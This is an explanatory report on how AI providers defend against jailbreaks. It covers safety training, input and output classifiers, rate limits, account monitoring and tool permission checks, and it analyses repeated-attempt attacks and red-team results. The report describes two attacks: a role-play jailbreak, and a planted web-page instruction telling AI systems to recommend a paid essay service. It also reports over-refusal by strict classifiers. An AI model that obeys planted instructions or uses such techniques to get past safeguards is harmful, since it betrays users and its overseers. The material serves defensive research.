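# Layered defences against jailbreaks: safety training, classifiers, rate limits, account monitoring and permission checks

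## The attacker, the four layers and the two kinds of payoff

A jailbreak is a user's input, or series of inputs, that gets an AI system to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Most of these systems are assistants that run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to carry on a conversation. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep these models on their own servers and sell access, and other organisations use them to build products such as a shop's help desk or a school's homework assistant. All of them forbid some uses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) names biological weapons and attacks on computer systems as the two areas in which developers have put the most work into safeguards. A shop has more everyday concerns, such as keeping one customer from reading another's orders.

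Providers enforce these rules with four defences. Safety training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers, usually smaller models, score the assistant's inputs and outputs and block any that score too high. Rate limits cap the number of requests, or the amount of text, that one account, access key or network address may use in a given time. Account monitoring reviews an account's behaviour across many conversations and can lead to a warning or a ban. An attacker who keeps trying will often get through any one of these defences. Permission checks, which sit in the software tools that an assistant operates, restrict what a jailbroken assistant can reach rather than preventing the jailbreak.

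### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak can be harmless. Suppose, for example, that a school gives its pupils a homework assistant with instructions to offer hints and never write essays. A pupil asks for an essay on the French Revolution, and the assistant refuses. She then asks for a short play in which a schoolboy reads aloud his finished essay on the subject, and the assistant writes the play, including the full essay.

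People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, as the software developer Simon Willison complained in a blog post (2024). The American standards institute, NIST (2025), separates the attacks by who carries them out. A jailbreak comes from the main user, who wants to get round the restrictions on the system's output. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads while serving someone else, and the user is often the victim. For example, a web page about the Revolution could contain a hidden line telling AI systems to recommend a paid essay service, and the homework assistant could obey it without the pupil having done anything wrong.

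The terms overlap. NIST also uses "direct prompt injection" for a user's own attempts to override the designer's instructions, and a planted text can itself contain a jailbreak. Both attacks exploit the fact that a language model receives instructions and data through one channel. The attacker's identity still matters a good deal to the defender, because banning the account removes the attacker in a jailbreak but punishes the victim in a planted prompt injection.

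### The path of a request

Before any model processes the pupil's message, the provider's servers check that the account it came from is valid and has not used up its allowance. A rate limit depends only on quantity, so it would stop ten thousand messages in an hour whatever their subject but let a single dangerous one through. It also cannot detect that two accounts belong to one person. For this reason, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes an identity check at registration among the defences of a hypothetical developer. A banned user then has trouble coming back and risks drawing suspicion by trying.

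An input classifier then scores the message. If the score passes a threshold, the classifier blocks the message from reaching the model and, in the design of Clymer and colleagues, also logs the incident. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, the company can respond more mildly by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that guides the model's behaviour, to steer its reply. Because an input classifier scores a question before there is an answer, it has little evidence for flagging a dangerous question phrased in innocent words.

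The model then receives the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message, and writes its reply. Safety training takes effect here, as a tendency to decline harmful requests. The model has more context than a filter that reads one message, but it cannot verify who is typing or check a user's claim to be a nurse or a security tester. It also has no access to earlier chats unless the product supplies them, so it cannot connect the parts of a project that someone spreads over twenty conversations. NIST traces failures of safety training to two causes. The first is competing objectives, as when training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse; the pupil's play is an example. The second is that safety training did not cover the form of the request, although the model can interpret it from its general training.

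An output classifier examines the reply before the user receives it, or while the text is still appearing. Clymer and colleagues give it both the request and the reply, which helps with replies that are ambiguous by themselves. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) show it only the reply, so that wording that got past the input classifier does not also reach the output classifier directly. Under their rule, the user gets the reply only if f_in(q) < t_in and f_out(m(q)) < t_out, where q is the request, m(q) is the model's reply, f is each classifier's score and t is its threshold. Some filters score the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, and Timm and colleagues recommend screening the model's written reasoning as well. No output classifier can determine what the user will do with a reply or what related information the user already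 has.

Some requests require the model to use a tool. If the pupil asks for her history marks, the model cannot open the school's database itself. It writes a structured request that names a function and a pupil, and ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. That software may run under a system credential, the identity and rights that the whole application uses to access the database, and those rights may cover every pupil in the school. The output classifier can keep a classmate's marks out of the final reply, but if the tool sends an e-mail or changes a record, that may happen before there is a reply to check. A per-user permission check therefore belongs before the tool acts, with code outside the model testing whether the logged-in pupil is entitled to that exact record.

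The last layer is the review of logs. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for account-level signs of misuse. This can expose misuse that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. Anthropic also compares unusual spikes in activity with typical use. Clymer and colleagues describe penalties that escalate from a temporary suspension to a warning and then a ban, with human review and a report to the authorities in the worst cases. This layer covers the most activity but acts latest, so the user already has the text by the time an account is flagged. It can connect several accounts only if they leave some common trace.

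### The attacker

The attacker in this report is an ordinary user who sees only the model's replies. In NIST's terms, he has query access to a black box, meaning he can send any prompt but cannot inspect or change the model's parameters. People who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers present a different problem, since they face no provider's rate limits or monitoring and can train the model to stop refusing.

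An attacker may also retry for as long as he likes, so the effort needed to break a defence is a better measure of it than whether anyone can break it. Clymer and colleagues propose to measure this effort with a red team, people whom the developer pays to evade the safeguards. The developer plots the hours each member spends against the number of harmful requests fulfilled, then uses the curve in a model of how long real attackers would persist. Their example is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, whose project counts as a misuse attempt once it has taken more than two weeks. If getting past the safeguards takes such a person more time than the assistant would save, the safeguards have worked even though they can fail.

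The attacker can learn from refusals. McKenzie and colleagues assume he can infer whether the input classifier, the model or the output classifier stopped a request, and can therefore work on one obstacle at a time. Providers could try to make all refusals look alike, but honest users have a fair claim to know what happened to their requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to notify users of that model whenever a classifier blocks a request and passes it to a less capable model.

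After a ban, the attacker may also register a new account, if he can get past any identity checks. Or he may turn to a competitor. Timm and colleagues point out that someone stopped by one company's safeguards could shop around for a model that will help. A single provider can't prevent this, so the public's protection depends partly on whichever model of comparable ability has the weakest safeguards.

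### Text, and what the tools can reach

The payoff of a successful jailbreak is its value to the attacker, which depends on what they could already obtain or do without it. There are two kinds of payoff. One is text, such as instructions for a weapon or code for breaking into a network. The other is data the attacker obtains or actions they trigger through the assistant's tools, such as a stranger's file or an unapproved refund. NIST's list of attackers' aims separates enabling misuse from breaching privacy and integrity in much the same way.

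The value of text to an attacker changes over time. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity starts from "capability gain", which is how far a jailbreak takes the attacker beyond existing tools and information. It gives a hypothetical case based on Log4Shell, a real and notorious flaw in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when (the example supposes) no other tool could, its output would have been very valuable. The same output scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Existing tools improve, but so do the models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and devise ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

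When the attacker wants text, all four layers apply but permission checks do not, because the model composes its answer from what it learned in training and there is no record whose owner could be looked up. The same is true when an attacker runs an assistant with tools on his own computer and uses it to attack somebody else's network. The assistant takes actions, but with rights that the attacker granted, so a check of those rights would pass.

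Defenders are better placed when the attacker wants data or actions inside the provider's own systems. If a pupil asks for a classmate's marks and neither the classifier nor the model stops the request, the database can still withhold the marks. NIST recommends designing systems on the assumption that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it and that a model able to take harmful actions may take them. The protection then depends on how well the school has recorded who may see what, which is an old problem in computing and easier to solve than making a language model refuse reliably.

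### Defence in depth and its two errors

Engineers call a series of imperfect barriers defence in depth. McKenzie and colleagues also call it the Swiss cheese model, because every slice has holes and something gets through the stack only where the holes line up. Timm and colleagues compare it to an aircraft that can land safely after losing an engine.

The benefit depends on the barriers failing for different reasons. If two independent filters each miss a tenth of harmful requests, together they miss one in a hundred, but if the second misses exactly the same requests as the first, it adds nothing. NIST warns of such correlated failures between detection systems and the models they monitor, and the risk is clear when the classifier is itself a language model of similar design. The aircraft comparison also makes layered defences look slightly better than they are, because an aircraft's engines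 don't normally face an attacker who keeps trying new ways to make both fail.

Layers can also help one another. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, repeated blocks by a classifier lead to a suspension, and jailbreaks caught by the output classifier become training data for updates every 24 hours. A failed attempt then sets the attacker back, whereas otherwise it would be practice without any penalty.

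Every filter misses some attacks and also produces false refusals, in which the system declines or blocks a harmless request. Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, and it made the margin for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers larger than in any earlier launch. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later change after which the biology classifier blocks far fewer harmless requests than it did at launch.

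Small error rates matter because nearly all users are honest. If 100 requests in a million are harmful and a filter wrongly stops 1% of the rest, it blocks about 10,000 harmless requests to catch at most 100 harmful ones. Adding more filters makes this worse, since a harmless request must pass all of them. The other layers make similar errors. A class of thirty sharing one network address can hit a rate limit, and a security researcher can lose her account for doing her job.

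### Universal jailbreaks and attack success rates

Many jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works on most forbidden requests in a domain, so an attacker who discovers one can use it for many questions. Definitions vary. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one domain. Clymer and colleagues use a much stricter definition, which requires a mechanical or trivially easy procedure that turns any question into an input that gets the same response as unrestricted access would. A technique that worked on 80% of the test requests in a domain would meet only the first definition.

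The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which the attacker gets a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts. An attempt may be a single message or a whole conversation. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, stress that this is a fraction of requests, not of replies. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 50 requests, and gets one harmful reply to each of 20 requests and none to the other 30. The attack success rate is 40%, although only 20 of the 500 replies, or 4%, were harmful.

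The judge that decides which replies count as harmful may be a person, another language model or a crude search for phrases of refusal, and it only approximates the standard that the tester cares about. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable things, which requires knowing what counted as success, which requests the testers drew on and under what conditions the attacker worked. In medicine, they point out, no one would accept a new treatment as better because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old treatment's three-year rate. Nguyen and colleagues note that even equal numbers of attempts do not ensure a fair comparison, since one method may use far more computation per attempt than another. Still, the number of attempts is the first thing to look for beside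 any success rate, because even if each attempt has only a small chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds grows with repetition.

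## Repeated attempts against safety-trained models

How well safety training protects against a persistent attacker depends on how rare it makes harmful answers and how many attempts he can make.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which includes material on chemistry, malware and fraud. Nothing at this stage favours refusing a request over answering it. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) attacked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as it stood after this first stage, and an automatic judge marked about half of the answers to a typical request as harmful. The version that Alibaba had trained further as an assistant resisted far better, though the comparison is rough because Biroli set the strength of the attack separately for each model.

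Developers add most of this resistance through preference training. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person or another model picks the better one, which for a dangerous request is normally a refusal. Training then makes replies like the chosen one more likely and replies like the rejected one less likely. Some developers do this by reinforcement learning, in which a second model learns to predict the choices and its scores serve as a reward. Others use direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the choices directly, without a second model. Biroli notes that Google used reinforcement learning for its Gemma model and Meta used direct preference optimisation for Llama. Gemma was hard to break however the attacker varied a request, while Llama's resistance depended heavily on the particular variation. Two models are too few to show that the training method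 caused this difference.

Human choices are slow to collect and not always consistent, so developers also write policies that set out which requests the model should refuse or answer. The model, or another one, grades draft replies against the policy, and the grades become training data. Some developers also train the model to reason through the relevant rule before it answers.

A third kind of training uses known attacks. Red teams and software search for prompts that get past the model's safety training, and the developer adds those prompts to the training data with refusals as the correct replies. The developer also has to add similar-looking harmless prompts with helpful replies, or the model will start refusing those too. This training works best against attacks that resemble the ones in the training data.

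None of these methods removes what the model learned in the first stage; they change the probabilities of its replies. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the likeliest words. Preference training makes a harmful reply less probable relative to a refusal, but this effect usually weakens as the gap between the two probabilities grows. Developers also limit how far the model may drift from its earlier self so that it stays useful. A harmful reply therefore becomes unlikely but remains possible. The training examples also cover only a tiny part of all possible wordings, which is one of the two causes of failure that NIST names. A change of wording that a human reader would barely notice changes the model's internal numbers, and so changes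 the odds of a refusal.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a particular request produces a harmful answer. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attacker makes N independent attempts and p stays the same, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.001, a single attempt almost always fails, but at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds with probability 63%, and at least one of 10,000 with probability 99.995%. When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−pN), so the chance of success depends almost entirely on pN. If a developer makes harmful answers ten times rarer, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which may take little extra effort if a program makes them.

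The formula describes an attacker who retries without learning from refusals. An attacker who studies each refusal to improve the next attempt can raise p over time, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe such attacks.

It also applies to one request at a time, and this is where averages mislead. Suppose that a tester tries each request once and finds a success rate of 1%. That result fits a model on which every request has p = 0.01. It fits equally well a model on which half of the requests have p = 0.02 and the other half have p = 0. The two respond very differently to a persistent attacker:

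| Attempts per request | Success rate if every request has p = 0.01 | Success rate if half have p = 0.02 and half p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

At 100 attempts, each of the weaker requests succeeds at least once with probability 87%, and since these make up half of the total, the overall rate is 43%. Putting the mean of 0.01 into the formula gives 63%. The formula always overestimates the rate when requests differ, because retries add less and less for requests that have probably succeeded already. The tester needs to know how p varies between requests, and cannot learn this from one attempt at each.

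### Best-of-N in 2024

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how well repeated attempts worked against the leading models of the time. They attacked eight text models with 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful test requests. For each request, a program sent the model a randomly altered copy, and another model graded the reply. The program repeated this until it got a harmful answer or reached 10,000 attempts. The alterations were superficial, and the program did not adjust them in response to failures. People then reviewed every reply the grader had flagged and counted it as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

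The attack succeeded on 89% of the requests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 78% with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the researchers asked each question once in its plain form, the success rate was 0.6% (one request in 159) for Sonnet and zero for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also attacked a version of Llama 3 8B trained with "circuit breakers", which disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. The attack succeeded less often on this version than on ordinary Llama, but still worked on 52% of the requests.

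Most attacks on the Claude and GPT models needed far fewer than 10,000 attempts. With 100 attempts per request, the success rate was already 41% for Sonnet and 50% for GPT-4o, and the GPT-4o run cost $9.

Both the random alterations to the requests and the randomness in the model's replies helped the attacker. To separate the two effects, Hughes and colleagues also sent each unaltered request 500 times. On the strongest model from each company, the altered copies succeeded on between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests. They then reran the main attack at temperature zero, which removes nearly all randomness from the replies, and the success rates fell by between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points. The alterations alone could therefore produce much of the attack's success.

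However, the attack did not produce reliably reusable jailbreaks. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 30% of the time on average, from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Sonnet. They found no pattern that separated successful prompts from failed ones. But underlying requests that were hard to jailbreak on one model tended to be hard on the others too, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

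Providers have since replaced all of these models. The study also did not test providers' full defences. The researchers switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, as an attacker could, and no ban interrupted their thousands of attempts. The results are best read as a measure of how well safety training resists a patient, unskilled attacker.

### The power law and its origin

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate rose in a regular way over several orders of magnitude. Writing ASR for the attack success rate, they fitted the curve

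−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each model. This is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. To see how it behaves, take b = 0.3, so that ten times as many attempts cut −log(ASR) in half. An attack that succeeds on 25% of the requests after 10 attempts then succeeds on 50% after 100, 71% after 1,000 and 84% after 10,000. By fitting the curve to the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers could predict the text success rates at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, although they consistently guessed too low for models that ended with high rates.

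The slow climb is surprising because the retry formula predicts a much faster one. If a single request has a 50% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, it has a 99.9% chance within 1,000, not 71%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and confirmed that each individual request follows the fast exponential curve, while the power law appears only in the average across requests.

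Their explanation is that p varies enormously between requests and is close to zero for many of them. After N attempts, nearly all the requests with p well above 1/N have succeeded, but few of those with p well below 1/N have. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/N. If that share shrinks in proportion to N^(−b), so does −log(ASR), which nearly equals the share still unsuccessful once most requests have succeeded. Each tenfold increase in attempts gets some harder requests through but leaves even harder ones still blocked.

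Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent b appears at large N if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild mathematical conditions, only if it is. This also explains an exception in the 2024 data. The success rate against ordinary Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. The researchers found that every request to that model had succeeded within the available attempts, so none were hard enough to slow the rise in the average success rate.

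The power law may partly result from how people build tests. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat curve. A different set of forbidden requests could produce a different exponent, or no stable exponent.

### Forecasting a long attack from a short one

Making ten thousand attempts at each of several hundred requests is a lot of testing, so a developer would rather make 100 attempts at each and calculate the chance of success over more. Putting each request's observed success rate into the retry formula fails for the requests that matter most. A request with p = 0.001 will probably show no successes in 100 attempts, so its calculated chance of success is zero for any number of attempts.

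Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by estimating the whole spread of p at once. They assume that the values of p across the requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Given that assumption, the number of successes in a fixed number of attempts follows a known pattern, the beta-binomial distribution. The tester counts the successes for each request and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. For large N, the forecast is then

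ASR at N attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. The larger α is, the faster the unbroken share shrinks as the attacker keeps trying.

Their most accurate version starts from the success rate that the tester has actually seen after n attempts and uses only α to extend it:

ASR at N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n attempts) × (n/N)^α.

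For example, suppose that 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and that α is 0.4. If the attacker makes 1,000 attempts, the 40% that have not succeeded shrinks by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, so the forecast success rate is 84%. At 10,000 attempts it is 94%.

The researchers tested the beta method with three kinds of attack on two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, using two automatic judges. From 100 attempts per request, the method forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious calculation. In one case the true rate was 75.2%, and the beta method forecast 74.3% while the obvious calculation gave 63.4%. The beta method's largest error was an underestimate of about 6 points.

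The ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A table that ranks attacks by a single attempt could therefore lead a developer to prioritise the wrong one.

The forecast uses a beta distribution, which assigns no probability to p being exactly zero, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% as N grows. The 2024 power law has the same property, so neither formula can be used to show that some requests will never succeed. As Feng and colleagues point out, the fitted values also apply to only one combination of attack, model, judge and requests, and may change if the requests change.

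### The drifting exponent

In September 2026, Biroli disputed that the success rate follows a clean power law. Biroli proposes that each request sits behind a barrier, with barrier heights following a bell curve. Since p falls exponentially with barrier height, the logarithm of p is roughly normal. Very small values of p are then rarer than a beta distribution implies, and the exponent should keep rising with more attempts.

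On the two Qwen assistants that Biroli attacked with up to 10,000 variations of each request, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. After fitting the model to at most 100 variations, Biroli predicted the share of requests still unbroken at larger numbers of variations to within a factor of about 1.2. The beta method was off by a factor of 1.7 on one assistant and nearly 2 on the other.

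Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually turns into a fast exponential. Biroli attributes this to the size of the test set. Once the attack has succeeded on nearly all the requests in a set of 400, the curve depends on the hardest one left, and a single request follows the retry formula. A larger set would delay the change.

The evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a customer of a closed service cannot do. However, a check with altered text gave the same overall structure. The 2024 data also support the same conclusion, since the original forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models. A developer who extrapolates linearly from a short test is more likely to underestimate than overestimate a persistent attacker.

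### One attempt repeated a hundred times

All of these calculations assume that the N attempts are separate. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in July that some of the attempts in *Depth, Not Breadth* were not. In part of their experiment, they used the same prompt every time for each request and ran the model at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The hundred stored replies were all genuine, but apart from small computational noise they were copies of a single attempt. The retry formula is meaningless for such data, and reading the replies one by one would not have exposed the mistake.

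Repeated attempts can give different results only if the prompt changes or if the model or one of its defences is random. Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1, reran the whole experiment and proposed a simple check, which divides the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts. In their corrected main results, the typical ratio was between 0.97 and 1. A low ratio should prompt a closer look, but it does not prove an error, because a classifier that blocks every attempt returns the same standard refusal each time.

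The 2024 study is safe from this objection, since its program altered every copy and the models ran at temperature 1.

The corrected experiments show that a defence's score on single attempts can be a poor guide to how well it withstands repeated ones. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, a defence that asks the model to judge each request before answering it stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, while a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. But after 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, the attacker had succeeded on 12 requests against the first defence and 10 against the classifier. The classifier let through far more attempts, but they were concentrated on a few requests.

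Another weakness of the self-judging defence is that the model produces its verdict and answer in one piece of text, so every retry gives the attacker a new verdict. When Zhang and colleagues set Gemma's temperature to zero, the number of broken requests fell from 12 to none. The same change only reduced the number from 21 to 17 for a defence that got its verdict from a separate model with its temperature fixed at zero. This is a good reason to keep screening separate from answering, although the researchers did not measure how many harmless requests either arrangement refuses.

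### Refusals counted and answers graded

Repeated attempts also magnify the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, the retry formula predicts that 63% of safe requests will show at least one false "success" after 100 attempts. Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by having people review the flagged replies.

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported sending 50 harmful requests to an old open model, Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, with the same wording and at the software's default temperature. The attack success rate was 100% when they checked only for common refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier, 50% when another model graded whether the answers were specific and convincing, and about 42% in an informal review by one of the researchers. Some replies without a refusal were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

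So the 100% is a poor measure of danger. But the 50% is still striking, because in the study's main test a single attempt at each of the same 50 requests never succeeded under any of the three automatic methods.

Other studies found gaps of similar size. Biroli gave the same replies to two automatic judges; one marked 4.4% as unsafe and the other 0.3%. A blind human audit found that 14% of the replies the first judge marked unsafe were harmful, compared with 79% for the second. Zhang and colleagues recounted the successes of their strongest attack on the self-judging defence, keeping only those where the answer gave useful operational detail. The count fell from 67 to 24 out of 100 on Llama, from 22 to 8 on Qwen and from 15 to 1 on Gemma.

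An attacker has the same difficulty as the tester in judging answers. If he asks for instructions he couldn't have written himself, he may not be able to tell the one good answer from many plausible but wrong ones. An attacker who wants working code can test each answer by running it, so repeated attempts probably help him more.

### What a defender can conclude

A single-attempt success rate alone is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed. A report is more useful if it also gives the success rate after different numbers of attempts and shows how the successes are spread across requests.

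By the retry formula, p must be no more than about one in a million to keep the chance of even one harmful answer below 1% over 10,000 attempts. Testing can hardly confirm a figure that low. If a tester makes 10,000 independent attempts at a request and all of them fail, he can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below 0.0003. An attacker who also makes 10,000 attempts could still have up to a 95% chance of success.

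A provider can lower p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, by adding layers that fail on different attempts, or lower N, the number of attempts, with bans that cut the attempts short. Because the risk depends on the product of p and N, limiting an attacker to 100 attempts instead of 10,000 reduces it about as much as making harmful answers a hundred times rarer.

A request whose p is zero stays safe however long the attacker continues, as when the model never learned the information. It's less clear that safety training can reduce p to zero. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that training may only suppress harmful answers to a low probability, but they offer this as a hypothesis and say that their results do not show a p above zero for every request. Hughes and colleagues thought that their attack might eventually break any request, but said that this needed testing at much larger N. Under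 the stricter grading in Biroli's study, up to 43 of 400 requests never succeeded in 10,000 attempts. Their p may be zero or just very small. The difference stops mattering to a provider once p is small enough, because an attacker facing a p of one in a billion would need about a billion attempts.

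## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic built classifiers around its Claude models to back up their safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which aims to stop universal jailbreaks that extract detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers chose this narrow aim because a novice trying to build such a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that worked on one in ten would be of little use.

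### From written rules to training examples

The system starts from a constitution, a list in plain English of the kinds of content to block and to allow. The published example for chemical weapons blocks help with obtaining restricted chemicals or evading export controls, among other things. It allows school chemistry, common medicines, batteries and the chemistry of cooking. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the work, gives a shorter example in which the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

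To produce labelled examples for training the classifiers, the researchers used a version of Claude that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to refuse. It wrote questions on every subject in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed accidental refusals. Software multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Each altered copy kept its label, which taught the classifiers to recognise a subject in unfamiliar wording. The researchers also added ordinary harmless questions collected by contractors. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples the same way, without waiting for real attacks to accumulate.

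The examples of allowed content were as important as the forbidden ones. Including them improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, probably because they showed where the boundary lay. For a classifier that guards against chemical weapons, the researchers deliberately labelled phishing scams and ransomware as harmless, because other defences are meant to handle those. They also found it best to build the classifier from a model that had not yet had safety training. A safety-trained model may already treat all talk of explosives as dangerous, which makes it harder to teach a finer distinction.

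### Scoring the input and the reply

The input classifier is a language model that reads the user's whole input inside a template describing the task. The template ends in an unfinished sentence, and the score depends on the probability the model assigns to "harmful" as the continuation. The researchers also trained the classifier to block users' attempts to agree on a code with the assistant, because a coded reply might get past the output classifier.

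The output classifier has to work while the reply is still appearing, because chat users expect text at once. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If that probability passes a threshold, the server stops the reply.

Each training example has one label for the whole reply, although the classifier must give a score at every token. Let s_t be its score after token t. A reply that has been cut off cannot resume, so what matters in use is the highest score so far. The researchers therefore trained the classifier on a mixture of the two:

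prediction after t tokens = (1 − w) × s_t + w × max(s_1, …, s_t).

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. If training used only the maximum from the start, just one token in each reply would supply a correction, which can make learning unstable.

To test whether the output classifier stops replies before they reveal harmful information, the researchers cut off the replies to 10,000 synthetic attacks at the token where the classifier would have stopped them. An automatic judge found that 117 of the shortened replies, or 1.17% of all the attacks, already contained harmful information.

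The researchers chose the two classifiers' thresholds together, trying many combinations and keeping the one that blocked the most jailbreaks within set limits on false refusals. One limit let the classifiers add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false refusal rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. Setting these limits means deciding how many honest users to inconvenience. Anthropic later made a much more cautious choice for Claude Fable 5, whose filters at first reacted to the question "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

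### The prototype and its human testers

The researchers first tested a prototype that covered all four kinds of weapon. They built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded, and set the thresholds to favour security over convenience. Through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, they invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions for a reward of up to $15,000. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and had at least three blocked.

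The researchers estimated from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is a cautious one based on the low end of that range.

To grade an answer, a language model compared it with a checklist of technical points taken from the answers of a Claude model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as that model's average answer. The testers submitted 113 reports. None passed on all ten questions, but nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required the full detail of that model's answers, no report passed on more than five questions, though the most successful tester reached six by combining reports.

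The testers had some advantages over a real attacker. They knew how the system was arranged, and after their first submission they learned which answers had passed. But they could collect their reward for answers with half the detail, so they had little reason to push further. Many of the best reports also exploited the checklist rather than the classifiers. Some testers reworded a question until it was almost innocent, and others asked for very long answers that scored points through length. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a software fault that had sent testers up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply.

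The researchers also replayed a sample of the testers' prompts against different arrangements of the defences:

| Arrangement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The rate was low even without any defences, probably because the testers had changed the questions so much that the answers no longer covered the checklist. Safety training did little to stop these prompts, which people had written to get past a safety-trained model, so almost all of the protection came from the classifiers.

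However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. No company could sell an assistant that refused so many requests, so the human test is evidence about how the prototype performs at an extreme threshold setting.

### The updated version and the synthetic attacks

To make the system practical, the researchers greatly expanded the list of harmless subjects, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. This version covered only chemical weapons. They tested it with software-generated attacks that used known and new jailbreak techniques to target ten questions. Anthropic puts the number of attacks at 10,000.

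The attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86% of the time with safety training alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The 86% does not represent typical jailbreaks, because the researchers had already discarded prompts that failed against a model without safety training. The 4.4% is not comparable with the results of the human test, because an answer in this test needed to cover only a quarter of the topics in an undefended answer, including at least two harmful ones, and no human tester was adapting to the refusals. The researchers found that no single technique got answers to all ten questions.

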